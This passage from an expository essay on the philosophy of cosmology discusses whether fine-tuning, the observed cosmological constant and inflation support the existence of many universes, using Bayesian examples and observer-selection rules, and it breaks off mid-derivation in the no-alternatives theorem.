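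*The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) makes a similar change to an analogy by the astronomer Martin Rees, who compared a multiverse to a large clothes shop, where finding a suit that fits is no surprise. In the revised version, the customer happens to be standing in front of a particular suit, and the fact to be explained is that this suit fits.

Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, replies that we have to consider the procedure by which somebody came to observe the universe with life in it. This seems to be the right question, but stories like Jane's do not answer it. Jane can identify her egg and her doctor however the dice landed, so she can ask how likely that egg was to succeed. We know our universe only as the one we are in, and did not pick it out before checking whether it had life.

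### Which universe is "this" one?

Isaacs and colleagues think White's calculation goes wrong here. They imagine that there are either one or two universes, labelled "Universe One" and "Universe Two" on the outside, where nobody can read the labels. Roger lives in Universe One and calls his universe Alpha. Universe One had a 1 in 10 chance of permitting life, but Roger does not know that Alpha is Universe One, so he cannot simply use that figure for Alpha.

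How we name a universe can make a large difference to how confident we should be that it permits life. Suppose there are two universes, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of permitting life, and we use "Beta" for Universe One if it permits life and for Universe Two otherwise. We should be 19% confident that Beta permits life, because it does so if either universe does, even though whichever universe Beta is had only a 1 in 10 chance. It is not obvious whether "our universe" works more like "Universe One" or "Beta".

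White later dropped the name and asked whether more universes make it more likely that *I* observe anything. This is a self-locating question, so the answer depends on a rule for counting observers. Isaacs and colleagues return to the choice between one universe and four. They suppose that each universe with life contains one person, in a room that is equally likely to be black, white, red or green, and that you find yourself in a black room. The colour stands for the ordinary details of a person's experience.

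| Rule | Bayes factor for four universes if every universe has life | Bayes factor if 1 in 10 has life |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only whether somebody is in a black room | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| SSA | 1 | 3.44 |
| SIA | 4 | 4 |

All three rules favour four universes when life is rare. SSA does so because it excludes possibilities with no observers, which are more probable if there is only one universe. SIA weights each hypothesis by the expected number of people in your position, which is four times as high if there are four universes.

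But SIA gives the same factor whether life is rare or guaranteed. White noticed this and concluded that an argument from SIA is not an argument from fine-tuning. He also claimed that fine-tuning would weaken such an argument, since each additional universe would add fewer people. Isaacs and colleagues point out that this second claim is mistaken, because making life ten times rarer divides the expected number of people by ten on both hypotheses, so the ratio stays at four. They accept his main point, though, that the reason SIA gives for believing in many universes does not depend on fine-tuning.

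Isaacs and colleagues also try to show that a better rule, if someone finds one, will still favour many universes. If each universe again has a 1 in 10 chance of life, the probability that exactly one has life is 10% with one universe and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, with two. Once we know that exactly one has life, nothing we see can tell us whether there is also an empty one. Our evidence must therefore favour two universes by at least 1.8 to 1. Similar reasoning works for any number of universes smaller than 1/p, where p is the chance of life in each. Larger numbers also require the assumption that our evidence would not favour a single universe if every universe had life.

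Their proofs assume that the universes are independent and that our evidence depends only on what is in our own universe. They also treat the existence of observers as something we learn. The philosopher Kenneth Boyce questions this last assumption in *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*. He argues that to know what *fine-tuning* shows, we should take this universe's existence as given and ask what its being fit for life adds.

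In his example, two fair coins decide whether each of two rooms exists. Any room that exists contains a sleeper, who wakes only if a pair of dice comes up double six. Jane wakes in one of the rooms. Before she considers any evidence about herself, the probability that both rooms exist is 1/4. Given that *this* room exists, it is 1/2, because only the other room's coin is in doubt. Under a rule that generalises SIA, learning that she woke leaves it at 1/2, so all the support for both rooms existing came from this room's existence and none from the dice.

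Under SSA, the probability that there are two rooms is 1/3 if every sleeper is certain to wake and about 49.7% if each wakes only on a double six. Because both figures are below 1/2, Boyce concludes that there is evidence against two rooms and that the dice only weaken it. Someone who starts from 1/3 could just as well say that the dice support two rooms. The disagreement is about what to count as background knowledge, and Jane never knew that her room existed without also knowing whether she would wake in it.

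White seems right that "some universe permits life" leaves out something we know. But "this universe permits life" has no definite likelihood until we say how we identify this universe. If we could identify it independently, like the throw in front of the gambler, the Bayes factor would be 1. Since we know it only as the universe we are in, the factor depends on a disputed rule about observers. The most natural rule that makes fine-tuning matter is SSA, which also leads to the doomsday argument. So it is reasonable to think fine-tuning gives some support to many universes, but not to treat the factor of 1,600 as if it came from an ordinary measurement.

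The philosopher Rodney Holder gave a different reply in 2002. He argued that a universe's constants are part of what makes it the universe it is, so ours could not have had other constants, and the existence of more universes makes it more likely that ours exists. Goff objects that this would support many universes whatever the constants were, including constants that rule out life. He also argues that it does not fit the version of the many-universes hypothesis most popular among physicists. In that version, new universes keep forming as space expands, and string theory, a proposed theory of all particles and forces, allows many sets of constants. A chance process settles each universe's constants early in its history, so ours could have had different ones.

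### Probabilities for constants

All these calculations assume that p has a value. Several philosophers have argued that it does not, because a constant might have had any value from zero to infinity. If we treat all these values alike, every finite range has a probability of zero. A constant that could be anything up to $10^{100}$ without harming life would then be as fine-tuned as one that had to be right to ten decimal places. Goff notes that we need not consider an infinite range if a narrower one is natural. But this does not remove the problem, as the figures of 1 in 1,600 and 6% for the neutron show. The box factory problem also applies, since an even spread over a mass is not an even spread over its square.

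The physicists Sabine Hossenfelder and James Wells make the more basic objection that calling the constants' actual values improbable makes no sense if no random process set them. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) similarly holds that we can give our universe a probability only by comparing it with other universes, real or imagined.

Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, answers that probabilities express what we do not know, and that we can be uncertain about something that involves no chance. For example, the 10,000th binary digit of pi is fixed, but a person who has not worked it out should be 50% confident that it is a 1.

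Fowlie's example concerns the Z boson, a particle that helps to carry the weak nuclear force and has a mass M of about 100 GeV. (A GeV is 1,000 MeV.) One simplified theory has M² = μ², where μ is an unknown constant. Another has M² = Λ² − μ², where Λ is the Planck scale, about $10^{18}$ GeV. In the second theory, μ² must match Λ² to about one part in $10^{32}$, or M would be far too large. If we give μ the same prior in both theories, spread evenly over powers of ten, the Bayes factor is

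$$\frac{M^2}{\Lambda^2-M^2}\approx\left(\frac{10^2}{10^{18}}\right)^2=10^{-32}$$

against the second theory. This is an extreme case of the penalty that averaging imposes on any flexible hypothesis. Someone could cancel it by spreading μ over $10^{32}$ times as many powers of ten in the first theory as in the second, but Fowlie calls that contrived. He accepts Hossenfelder's point that a person might think the first theory far less plausible to begin with.

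Fowlie seems to be right that we can assign probabilities to constants without physical randomness. However, he compares two theories about one universe, and the inference to many universes also needs a physical process that varies the constants between them. Suppose that four universes have the *same* constants, and that, in our ignorance of their values, we give a probability of 1/10 to those constants permitting life. Either all four universes permit life or none does, so the probability that some universe permits it is still 1/10. The Bayes factor for four universes over one is therefore 1, even if our evidence is only that some universe permits life.

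A multiverse hypothesis has to include a process that generates universes with different constants, and this lowers its prior probability. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) stresses that standard cosmology does not predict a multiverse. Some theories of the early universe do, but they rely on unconfirmed physics.

### Rare life and many quantum histories

Many-worlds quantum mechanics has a source of variety already. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, argues that if life is rare, its existence supports theories on which many histories really happen. The branches normally share the same laws and constants, so they could not explain the mass of the neutron. But they differ in which molecules meet, and so could explain how life began if that took an extraordinary chemical accident. (Baxter mentions speculative theories in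 which the constants differ between branches as well.)

Suppose life originates separately an average of λ times in one history, and λ is 1/1,000. If there is only one history, the probability that it contains life is about 0.1%. If there are enormously many, life almost certainly begins in some of them, which gives a Bayes factor of about 1,000 in favour of many histories. Only about λ/2, or 0.05%, of histories with life have a second origin, so our failure to find life elsewhere would be unsurprising. Baxter argues that people who reply that life is common have to explain why we have seen no sign of it. But finding no life elsewhere does not itself favour many histories, because a single history with life would probably be just as empty.

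The conclusion depends on life being rare, and nobody knows whether it is. Baxter also takes the evidence to be that living observers exist somewhere in reality, which is close to "some universe permits life". White's objection therefore applies again, and many worlds adds the familiar problem that somebody sees every possible result of an experiment, however strange. Baxter agrees that ordinary predictions must weight branches by the Born rule, but argues that the rule need not settle why there are any observers.

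SSA lets us separate these questions. We could first ask how likely observers are to exist under each theory, which gives the factor of 1,000, and then use the Born rule to ask what an observer should expect to see. Occurring in a branch of tiny weight would then not raise the probability of a strange experimental result. If we instead use the total weight of the branches with life as the likelihood, many histories also gets 0.1%, and the Bayes factor is 1.

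## Predicting the cosmological constant from many universes

One argument for other universes predicts a value for the cosmological constant that astronomers can check. The cosmological constant is the simplest form of dark energy, a fixed amount of energy in every cubic metre of empty space. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares it with ordinary matter. If a box doubles in volume with no particles added, the density of matter halves, but the density of the cosmological constant stays the same. As space expands, the constant therefore comes to outweigh matter and makes the expansion accelerate. Astronomers measure it at about $6\times10^{-27}$ kilograms per cubic metre, the mass of fewer than four hydrogen atoms, yet it makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe.

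Physicists would have expected far more, because quantum theory implies that empty space has energy. Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, notes that some calculable contributions exceed what observations allow by about 120 orders of magnitude. Other contributions might cancel these, but the cancellation would have to be accurate to 120 decimal places. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, regard the most common version of the calculation as flawed. The version they prefer makes the energy density proportional to the fourth power of a particle's mass. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, has a mass more than $10^{14}$ times too large to match the observed value, so the predicted density is still about $10^{57}$ times too large.

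### How large the constant could be

In 1987 Weinberg asked how large the cosmological constant could be without preventing galaxies from forming. John Barrow and Frank Tipler had already noticed that there must be a limit, according to *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems*, but Weinberg was the first to calculate it.

Galaxies grew from regions of the early universe that were slightly denser than their surroundings. Gravity pulled more matter into these regions, and as long as matter dominated the universe, the fractional excess grew in step with the distances between things. An excess of 0.5% would therefore reach about 100% after distances had grown 200-fold, and the region would then stop expanding and collapse. By that time the average density of matter would have fallen by a factor of 200³. If the cosmological constant outweighed matter before then, the accelerating expansion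 would pull matter apart faster than gravity could gather it. So the constant's density $\rho_V$ has to be less than roughly the early density of matter, $\rho_R$, times the cube of the early excess, $\delta_R$. Weinberg's calculation adds a numerical factor:

$$\rho_V<\frac{500}{729}\,\rho_R\,\delta_R^3$$

We can estimate the limit from the earliest known galaxies. In 2000, Weinberg used galaxies whose light left when distances were a sixth of what they are now. Matter was then about 200 times as dense as today, which puts the limit at nearly 90 times the observed dark energy. A large negative constant would also prevent life by making the universe collapse too soon.

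Anyone who sees galaxies can infer that the constant is below this limit, whether or not other universes exist. Other universes matter when we ask why the constant is below the limit, since a value chosen at random from the range that physicists expected would almost certainly be too large. Weinberg compares this to the Earth's distance from the Sun, which allows liquid water. That would be amazing if the Earth were the only planet, but there are vast numbers of planets, and we could only have evolved on a suitable one.

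### From a limit to a probability

A limit 90 times too high is much better than an error of 120 orders of magnitude, but Weinberg thought it was not good enough. We shouldn't expect to live in a universe where galaxies can only just form. He adopted what the physicist Alexander Vilenkin calls the principle of mediocrity, that our universe should be typical of those that contain intelligent life. If $\mathcal P(\rho_V)$ is the frequency of a value among universes and $\mathcal N(\rho_V)$ is the average number of observers in a universe with that value, the probability that an observer measures it is

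$$\mathcal P_{\rm obs}(\rho_V)=\frac{\mathcal N(\rho_V)\,\mathcal P(\rho_V)}{\int \mathcal N(\rho)\,\mathcal P(\rho)\,d\rho}$$

Nobody can calculate the number of observers. In *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg assume that this number is proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies, because the constant has almost no effect on a galaxy once it has formed.

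The following invented figures show how the formula works. They suppose that every value up to 1,000 times ours is equally frequent.

| Constant, as a multiple of ours | Share of universes | Matter that ends up in galaxies | Share of observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 0.9% | 20% | 9% |
| 10 to 100 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 45% |

Galaxies form most efficiently in universes like ours, but about 90% of observers measure a cosmological constant more than ten times as large as ours, because so many more universes have large values. Our value would be typical only if the fraction of matter in galaxies fell steeply at values not far above it.

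The assumption that all values are equally frequent looks like the indifference principle, which failed for the box factory. It is more defensible here because the range of values that allows life is so narrow. If we know that the factory's cubes have sides between 0.500 and 0.501 feet, the probability that a side is in the lower half of that range is 50% if we spread probability evenly over lengths, 49.98% over areas and 49.95% over volumes. The choice hardly matters, because any smooth curve is nearly flat over a small enough interval. The range that allows galaxies is only about $10^{-118}$ of the natural scale in physics.

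This reasoning would fail if the curve did something special at zero, which lies inside the range. Martel and colleagues argue that nothing in known physics makes zero energy special, and compare it to zero degrees Fahrenheit. The distribution of temperatures in Antarctic ice must tail off at absolute zero and the melting point, but we would not expect anything unusual at 0 °F.

The flat prior depends partly on a physical assumption that could be false, so *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) is not quite fair in describing the argument as one that claims to make a prediction from a lack of knowledge. Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin gave an example in *On likely values of the cosmological constant*. Suppose the energy of empty space depends on a field that took a random value in each universe. If all field values are equally probable, energies that correspond to a wide range of field values will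 be more frequent than the rest. Garriga and Vilenkin found a field for which this makes the frequency vary considerably within the range of energies that allows life. Weinberg replied in *A Priori Probability Distribution of the Cosmological Constant* that the frequency is flat for a large class of fields. We would need to know which kind of field exists, if any does, to settle the matter.

### How typical our value is

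Martel and colleagues published their calculation in 1998 but did it before astronomers had firm evidence of a positive constant. They found that our universe would be at the median of the distribution if the constant made up about 83% to 86% of its energy. Two years later Weinberg reported that the chance of observing 70% or less, as we do, is between 5% and 12%. He called our value a little low but not implausible.

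Later researchers had much better models of how galaxies make stars. Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018), in *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant*, simulated universes with cosmological constants from zero to 300 times ours. They found that even a tenfold increase has only a small effect on the number of stars, which drops significantly only when the constant is more than about 30 times ours. In our universe, star formation peaked about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and the expansion began to accelerate only at about 7.6 billion years. By then, most of the matter that will ever fall into galaxies had already fallen in.

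Sorini and colleagues used equations instead of a full simulation, which let them consider constants up to 100,000 times ours and follow star formation indefinitely into the future. In their model, 23% of the ordinary matter in our universe eventually becomes stars. This share peaks at 27% for a constant about a tenth of ours and falls below 5% only when the constant is more than 100 times ours. A large constant leaves fewer and smaller galaxies, but these are dense, so their gas cools quickly and keeps forming stars.

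| Calculation | Median constant, as a multiple of ours | Chance of a value as small as ours |
|---|---|---|
| Martel and colleagues, with Weinberg's later figures | not given | 5% to 12% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 45 to 59 | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| Oh and colleagues (2022), as reported by Sorini and colleagues | 8 | 12.9% |
| Sorini and colleagues | 539 | 0.5% |

The simulations by Oh and colleagues show that later work does not always make our value less typical. Star formation in their model declines more steeply as the constant grows, whereas the low figures come from models in which universes with large constants still make many stars. The difference from 1998 is probably partly because Martel and colleagues' main estimates count only matter in objects at least as massive as a bright galaxy. Smaller objects can form earlier, before a large constant dominates the expansion, and they found that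 counting objects as small as star clusters would raise the median.

The result also depends on the range of constants that a study considers. When Barnes and colleagues extended their results beyond 300 times our value, the median rose to about 200 times our value. Sorini and colleagues' figure could also change, because they do not explicitly model the energy that giant black holes release into galaxies. Including it might reduce star formation in universes with large constants, which would make our value more typical.

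The choice of a flat prior has an even larger effect. The energy density of empty space is proportional to the fourth power of an energy scale. Sorini and colleagues find that spreading probability evenly over that scale, instead of over the density, raises the chance of a value as small as ours from 0.5% to 39%. They do not adopt this prior, because they know of no theory that supports it and choosing it for its result would be tailoring. This prior also makes zero a special value and rules out negative constants, which string theory seems to produce more readily than positive ones.

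Other constants may vary as well. In Weinberg's formula, making the early excess of density ten times larger raises the limit a thousandfold, since denser regions collapse sooner. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* concludes that if both this excess and the cosmological constant vary between universes, each is about 100 times smaller in ours than its most likely value. *Naturalness* (2022), a survey by particle physicists, lists this as a potential loophole. Some combination of varying constants might make our universe typical, but each constant would then need a prior.

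### If dark energy is changing

*Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (Anchordoqui and Lüst, 2026) reviews evidence from DESI and other measurements that the density of dark energy has fallen by roughly 10% over the last several billion years. *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (Space Daily, August 2026) reported that a newer result had moved part of this evidence back towards a constant. The case for a change has since grown stronger. A catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars points to a change (Lea, 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*), and *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine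 Heymans says she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

A 10% change makes almost no difference to Weinberg's limit, which is about 90 times the observed density, and it doesn't explain why the density is so small. Weinberg pointed out in 2000 that if dark energy is a slowly changing field, physicists still have to explain why no large constant is added to the field's energy and why the field came to dominate at about the present time.

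The prior does change, since we now need one for the properties of a field as well as for a constant. Murai and Takahashi (2025), in *Why w ≠ -1?*, combine a negative cosmological constant with a light field that temporarily outweighs it. They count only observers who, like us, see an accelerating expansion. The ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, w, is exactly −1 for a true constant. In this model, observers should typically find that w differs from −1 by about 0.1, roughly the size of the effect that DESI suggests.

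This is less impressive than it sounds, because Murai and Takahashi wrote after DESI's first results. In the main version of their model, the density of dark energy could lie almost anywhere up to about 2,300 times the density we observe, so its small value remains unexplained. They can bring the expected density close to the observed one by reducing another property of the field. If they allowed arbitrarily large positive cosmological constants, or counted observers who see no acceleration, their prior would give infinite total probability to ever lighter fields, and they would have to change it.

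Dark energy that changes over time could be a bigger problem for the supply of universes, which physicists usually expect string theory to provide. Anchordoqui and Lüst stress that nobody has found a convincing way to get a stable universe with a positive cosmological constant from string theory. If there is no way, calculations that treat dark energy as a fixed positive number describe universes that cannot occur, and physicists would have to redo them with fields like Murai and Takahashi's.

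### Typical among whom?

These percentages all depend on assuming that we are typical observers, which in effect means applying the self-sampling assumption to a reference class that includes observers in every universe. Hartle and Srednicki object that we have no evidence that anything picked us at random from such a class. If one observer in 200 sees a constant as small as ours, we might simply be one of those observers.

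But without some assumption of this kind, the theory makes no prediction, because somebody observes every value that allows observers. Hartle and Srednicki therefore propose testing assumptions about typicality together with theories. We would give a prior probability to each combination of a theory and an assumption about which observers we are typical of, and update these probabilities by Bayes' theorem. If a combination makes our observations improbable, the assumption may be wrong rather than the theory.

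Most multiverse theories also imply infinitely many observers, so the fraction who see a given value of the cosmological constant is undefined until we choose a measure, which is a rule for weighting observers. Martel and colleagues avoided this problem by using the fraction of matter in galaxies instead of the number of observers, and admitted that they had not thought through the infinite case.

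Barnes and colleagues compare several measures. Under their mass-weighted measure, each piece of matter is equally likely to be in a universe with any given constant. The causal patch measure, which physicists proposed to solve a puzzle about black holes, counts only observers in the region that can still affect one chosen point in space at some future time. When the constant is larger, the expansion accelerates and distant regions lose contact sooner, so the patch contains less matter. The two measures give very different predictions for the constant, even with the same simulations and the same assumption that observers appear five billion years after their stars form.

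| Measure | Median constant, as a multiple of ours | Chance of a value as small as ours |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-weighted | 59 | 1.9% |
| Causal patch | 0.34 | 86% |

The causal patch measure makes our value of the constant typical, but for a reason that has little to do with Weinberg's. When Barnes and colleagues repeated the calculation as though the constant had no effect on star formation, the median moved only from 0.34 to 0.37, so the small size of the patch accounts for nearly all of the result. Sorini and colleagues find the motivation for such measures obscure, noting that galaxies on opposite sides of our sky may be out of contact with each other, yet each could contain observers.

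Barnes and colleagues argue that the good fit is no reason to prefer the causal patch, because someone could devise a measure that makes any chosen value practically certain. They think a measure should follow from the theory itself.

Hartle and Srednicki's proposal makes this more precise. If we give each of the two measures a probability of 1/2, observing our small constant raises the probability of the causal patch to about 98%. If we had given the causal patch only 1%, because we found it contrived, its probability would rise to about 31%, and the chance of a constant as small as ours, averaged over the two measures, would be about 2.7%. A measure tailored to the data should start much lower than 1%, so the data can favour a measure only if we had some reason to take it seriously beforehand.

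Barnes and colleagues also don't see how two measures could give different predictions from the same facts if a theory described every event in every universe. One answer is that a measure expresses a self-locating belief, about which observer we are. That seems right, but then physics may never determine which measure to use, and the prediction of the constant will depend partly on a philosophical choice.

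### Was the 1998 discovery a success?

In 1998, astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which implied a positive cosmological constant. Garriga and Vilenkin recall that this was a total surprise, since almost everyone had believed the constant must be zero. Some accounts credit Weinberg with foreseeing it. *The Cosmological Constant Problem, an Inspiration for New Physics* says he predicted in 1987 that astronomers would soon discover a non-zero constant, and *Naturalness* points to his argument's evident success well before the decisive measurement.

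Weinberg recounts that when physicists first applied the argument, counts of galaxies suggested that the constant made up only about 10% of the universe's energy, with a large uncertainty, which they recognised was too little for the argument to explain. The argument could therefore have turned out wrong, and for some years it seemed to be failing. Weinberg called the later discovery encouraging but not proof.

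The probability calculation was a less risky prediction than the limit, because Martel and colleagues already knew roughly what value they hoped to explain. Other astronomers had argued from several kinds of evidence that the constant made up about 65% of the universe's energy, but this was not settled, and early measurements of exploding stars pointed to less than 50%.

We can use invented figures to estimate how much the discovery supports the hypothesis that the constant varies between universes. Suppose that before 1998 a physicist gave 90% to the hypothesis that some principle makes the constant zero, 2% to the hypothesis that it varies, and 8% to everything else. The discovery rules out the first hypothesis. Suppose also that the chance of a positive constant no larger than ours is 1% under the remaining hypotheses. If the chance is 10% when the constant varies, as in Weinberg's calculation,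 the probability that it varies rises from 2% to about 71%. If the chance is 0.5%, as Sorini and colleagues calculate, the probability rises only to about 11%.

So the discovery favoured many universes mainly because it eliminated the most popular alternative, and how much it favoured them depends on the later calculations. Martel and colleagues wrote that their argument would not explain the constant's smallness if the constant were more than 100 times smaller than the average that observers see. The argument passes this test with their own figures but fails it with Sorini and colleagues' figures. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) tries to improve on a single test by calculating how typical several of our constants are under various assumptions about what life requires.

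Even a perfect prediction would leave the number of universes uncertain. Sorini and colleagues note that the probabilities are calculated the same way whether the other universes exist or are merely possible. If there were only one universe and a random process set its constant, then, given that the universe contains observers, we should expect roughly the same values as if there were many. But a single universe would have been extraordinarily lucky to contain any galaxies, and the dispute over the inverse gambler's fallacy is about whether that luck is evidence for other universes. Martel and colleagues concluded that astronomical observations alone cannot confirm that the constant varies, because we see only one universe. They hoped that advances in fundamental physics would settle whether some process produces others.

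## Support for a theory's unobservable claims from indirect evidence

Weinberg reasoned from a range of possible universes to the value of the cosmological constant that observers should measure. Physicists also reason in the opposite direction, from a theory that has passed tests to its unobserved implications. This worked for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. As Wolf (2023) recounts in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, by the early 1970s physicists were confident that the waves existed, although the first two decades of searching found nothing. They announced the first direct detection in 2016. Many cosmologists believe in other universes for a similar reason, but other universes may never be detected directly.

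### Inflation and the universes it may imply

They rely on inflation, the theory that the very early universe went through a brief stage of accelerating expansion, driven by the energy of a field that filled space. Inflation would explain several puzzling observations. The microwave background has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, although without inflation most of the regions it comes from could never have affected one another. If inflation happened, these regions were once close together. Inflation would also have made space almost exactly flat, as it appears to be. Tiny quantum variations in the field would have become the slightly denser regions that grew into galaxies, and the predicted statistical pattern of these regions matches the Planck satellite's measurements.

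In many models, inflation does not end everywhere at once. Each time inflation multiplies lengths by about 2.7, it multiplies volumes by about 20. If it ends in half of the volume during that time, the volume still inflating grows tenfold. So inflation never stops completely, and regions where it has ended keep appearing as separate "bubble" universes, one of which could be ours. Cosmologists call this eternal inflation. But Dawid and McCoy, in *Testability and Viability*, mention models favoured by Planck's data that do not generally produce other universes.

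We can use invented figures to illustrate how much the evidence for inflation supports the existence of hidden universes. Let T be a theory on which inflation is eternal, and let T′ be a rival that fits the same data without hidden universes. "Other" covers all remaining theories, and for simplicity we assume that none of them includes hidden universes.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
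|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (hidden universes) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| T′ (no hidden universes) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Other | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The evidence more than doubles the probability of hidden universes, from 20% to 43%, even though nobody has observed one. But it raises T′ by the same amount, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 1. If further data eliminated everything in the last row, T would reach 50% and could go no higher. In general, evidence that T and T′ predict equally well can't raise T above

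$$\frac{P(T)}{P(T)+P(T')}$$

Evidence from old rocks could support a claim about climate through the theory of continental drift because no serious rival explained the rocks without also implying the change in climate. The case for other universes is weaker to the extent that T′ is a serious rival.

The likelihood of 0.9 is also generous, because inflation is a large family of models. One survey that Wolf cites counts 74 of the simplest kind alone. As with the coin of unknown bias, the likelihood of the family is an average over its models. If a family has ten equally probable models, and only one of them fits the data, with a likelihood of 0.9, the family's likelihood is about 0.09. The data strongly favour that model over the other nine, but they don't favour the family over a rival whose likelihood is 0.1.

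In 2013 the physicists Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb argued that inflation had a problem of this kind, because the models that fit Planck's data were improbable given the theory itself. Dawid and McCoy point out that Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb had confused two classes of model, and that the class the data favour does not have the problem. But they have a related worry that theorists can build inflationary models so freely that, had the data been different, they might have built one to fit those data. If we lower the likelihoods of T and T′ from 0.9 to 0.3, the evidence raises T's probability only from 20% to 33%. Dawid and McCoy conclude that data alone do not yet give inflation as a whole significant support, although some of its models pass the tests. Many cosmologists disagree. In 2017 Alan Guth, one of inflation's inventors, and 32 co-signatories wrote that it had achieved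 "impressive empirical success", as van Dongen (2021) reports in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*.

### What could separate the rivals

A physicist might have reasons to reject the equal priors. Guth and his colleagues hold that inflation is generally eternal, in which case T′ covers only special cases. If we divide the same 40% as 38% for T and 2% for T′, the evidence in the table raises T to 81%. The evidence leaves the odds between T and T′ at 19 to 1, so the case for T over T′ depends on whether models that stop inflating everywhere really are contrived. Physicists could answer this if they knew which field drove inflation, since they could then calculate whether that inflation is eternal. But inflation probably took place at energies of around $10^{15}$ GeV, far beyond the reach of any collider.

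T may also predict something that T′ does not, such as the circular marks that collisions with other bubbles would leave in the microwave background. Even if collisions are common, we could expect to see a mark only if inflation inside our bubble was short enough not to stretch it beyond what we can observe. Suppose a search has a 10% chance of finding a mark if T is true, and a 0.1% chance of finding a convincing lookalike if T′ or "other" is true. Finding a mark would then raise the probability of T from 43%, its posterior in the table, to nearly 99%. Finding none would lower it to 40% and raise the probability of T′ to 45%.

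Failed searches are only weak evidence against versions of T that predict collisions too rare to detect, so each failure shifts more of T's remaining probability to those versions.

Some rival theories replace inflation with a "bounce", in which the universe contracted slowly before it began to expand. Wolf explains that a slow contraction smooths and flattens space much as inflation does. Theorists modify gravity to keep the equations from breaking down at the bounce, and they also need an extra field to produce the right pattern of dense regions. But bouncing models predict hardly any gravitational waves from the early universe, and Planck has found none. Many inflationary models do predict such waves, so detecting them would count against most bouncing models. It would raise the probability of both eternal and non-eternal inflation, however, and would not help decide between them unless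 the strength of the waves favoured particular models.

### Dawid's three arguments

Anyone who infers other universes from inflation must eventually claim that no good theory without them fits the data. The philosopher of science Richard Dawid calls this step "a pure case of a no-alternatives argument" in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), an exchange with Ellis published in *Inference*.

Dawid developed his account of such arguments mainly for string theory, which replaces particles with tiny vibrating strings. Its supporters expect its characteristic effects only at energies many orders of magnitude beyond present experiments, yet many of them are confident that it is right. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) argues that this confidence can be reasonable. He calls the support "non-empirical confirmation", meaning support from observations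 about how research has gone, which the theory does not itself predict. He excludes a theory's elegance and physicists' gut feelings, since nobody can measure these well or show that they are linked to success.

The no-alternatives argument starts from the fact that physicists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one. Supporters of string theory say that if we keep the basic principles of quantum field theory, replacing particles with strings seems to be the only way to include gravity. But perhaps physicists have not been clever enough to find the alternatives.

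A theory may also explain things it wasn't designed to explain. In string theory, the particle that would carry gravity turns out to be one way a string can vibrate. Physicists have also calculated the entropy of certain black holes by counting the states of strings. Dawid thinks such surprises suggest that there are few possible theories. If three theories solve twelve problems between them, and no two solve the same one, each solves four on average. If there were a thousand theories, we would have no reason to expect a theory built for one problem to solve another. But the problems might be connected at a deeper level, so that several different theories would solve them all.

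The last argument relies on the record of similar theories. Before 2012 nearly all particle physicists believed in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles can have mass, because they saw no other way to make their theory work. In 2012 experimenters found the Higgs boson. If theories that physicists trusted for such reasons usually passed their tests later, a new theory of the same kind probably will too. But it is hard to say which theories are of the same kind.

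Dawid admits that each of these arguments is weak alone, but thinks they make up for one another's weaknesses. If physicists found no alternatives to a theory because they were bad at finding them, their favourite theories should often have failed in the past, so a good record counts against that explanation. The failed search also helps define which earlier theories belong in the record.

### The no-alternatives theorem

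Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search for alternatives to a theory can raise the probability that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. They treat the number of alternatives as unknown. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments.

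The theorem has five assumptions:

1. Once we know the number of alternatives, learning that the search failed tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
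5. There are at least two numbers of alternatives, both with some probability, such that the smaller number makes both a failed search and the theory's adequacy more likely.

It follows that P(A | F) is greater than P(A). The theorem still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we are not certain that there are.

In a simple case, there are either few alternatives or many, and we think these equally likely. The theory has a 0.5 chance of being adequate if there are few and a 0.1 chance if there are many, so its prior probability is 0.30. The search has a 0.8 chance of failing if there are few alternatives and a 0.3 chance if there are many. When it fails,

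$$P(A\mid F)=\frac{0.5\times0.8\times0.5+0.5\times0.3\times0.1}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}=\frac{0.215}{0.55}\approx0.39$$

The failed search has raised the theory from 30% to 39%. To see why it must rise, write y₁ and y₂ for the probabilities of few and many alternatives, t₁ and t₂ for the theory's chance of being adequate in each case, and f₁ and f₂ for the search's chance of failing. The increase is

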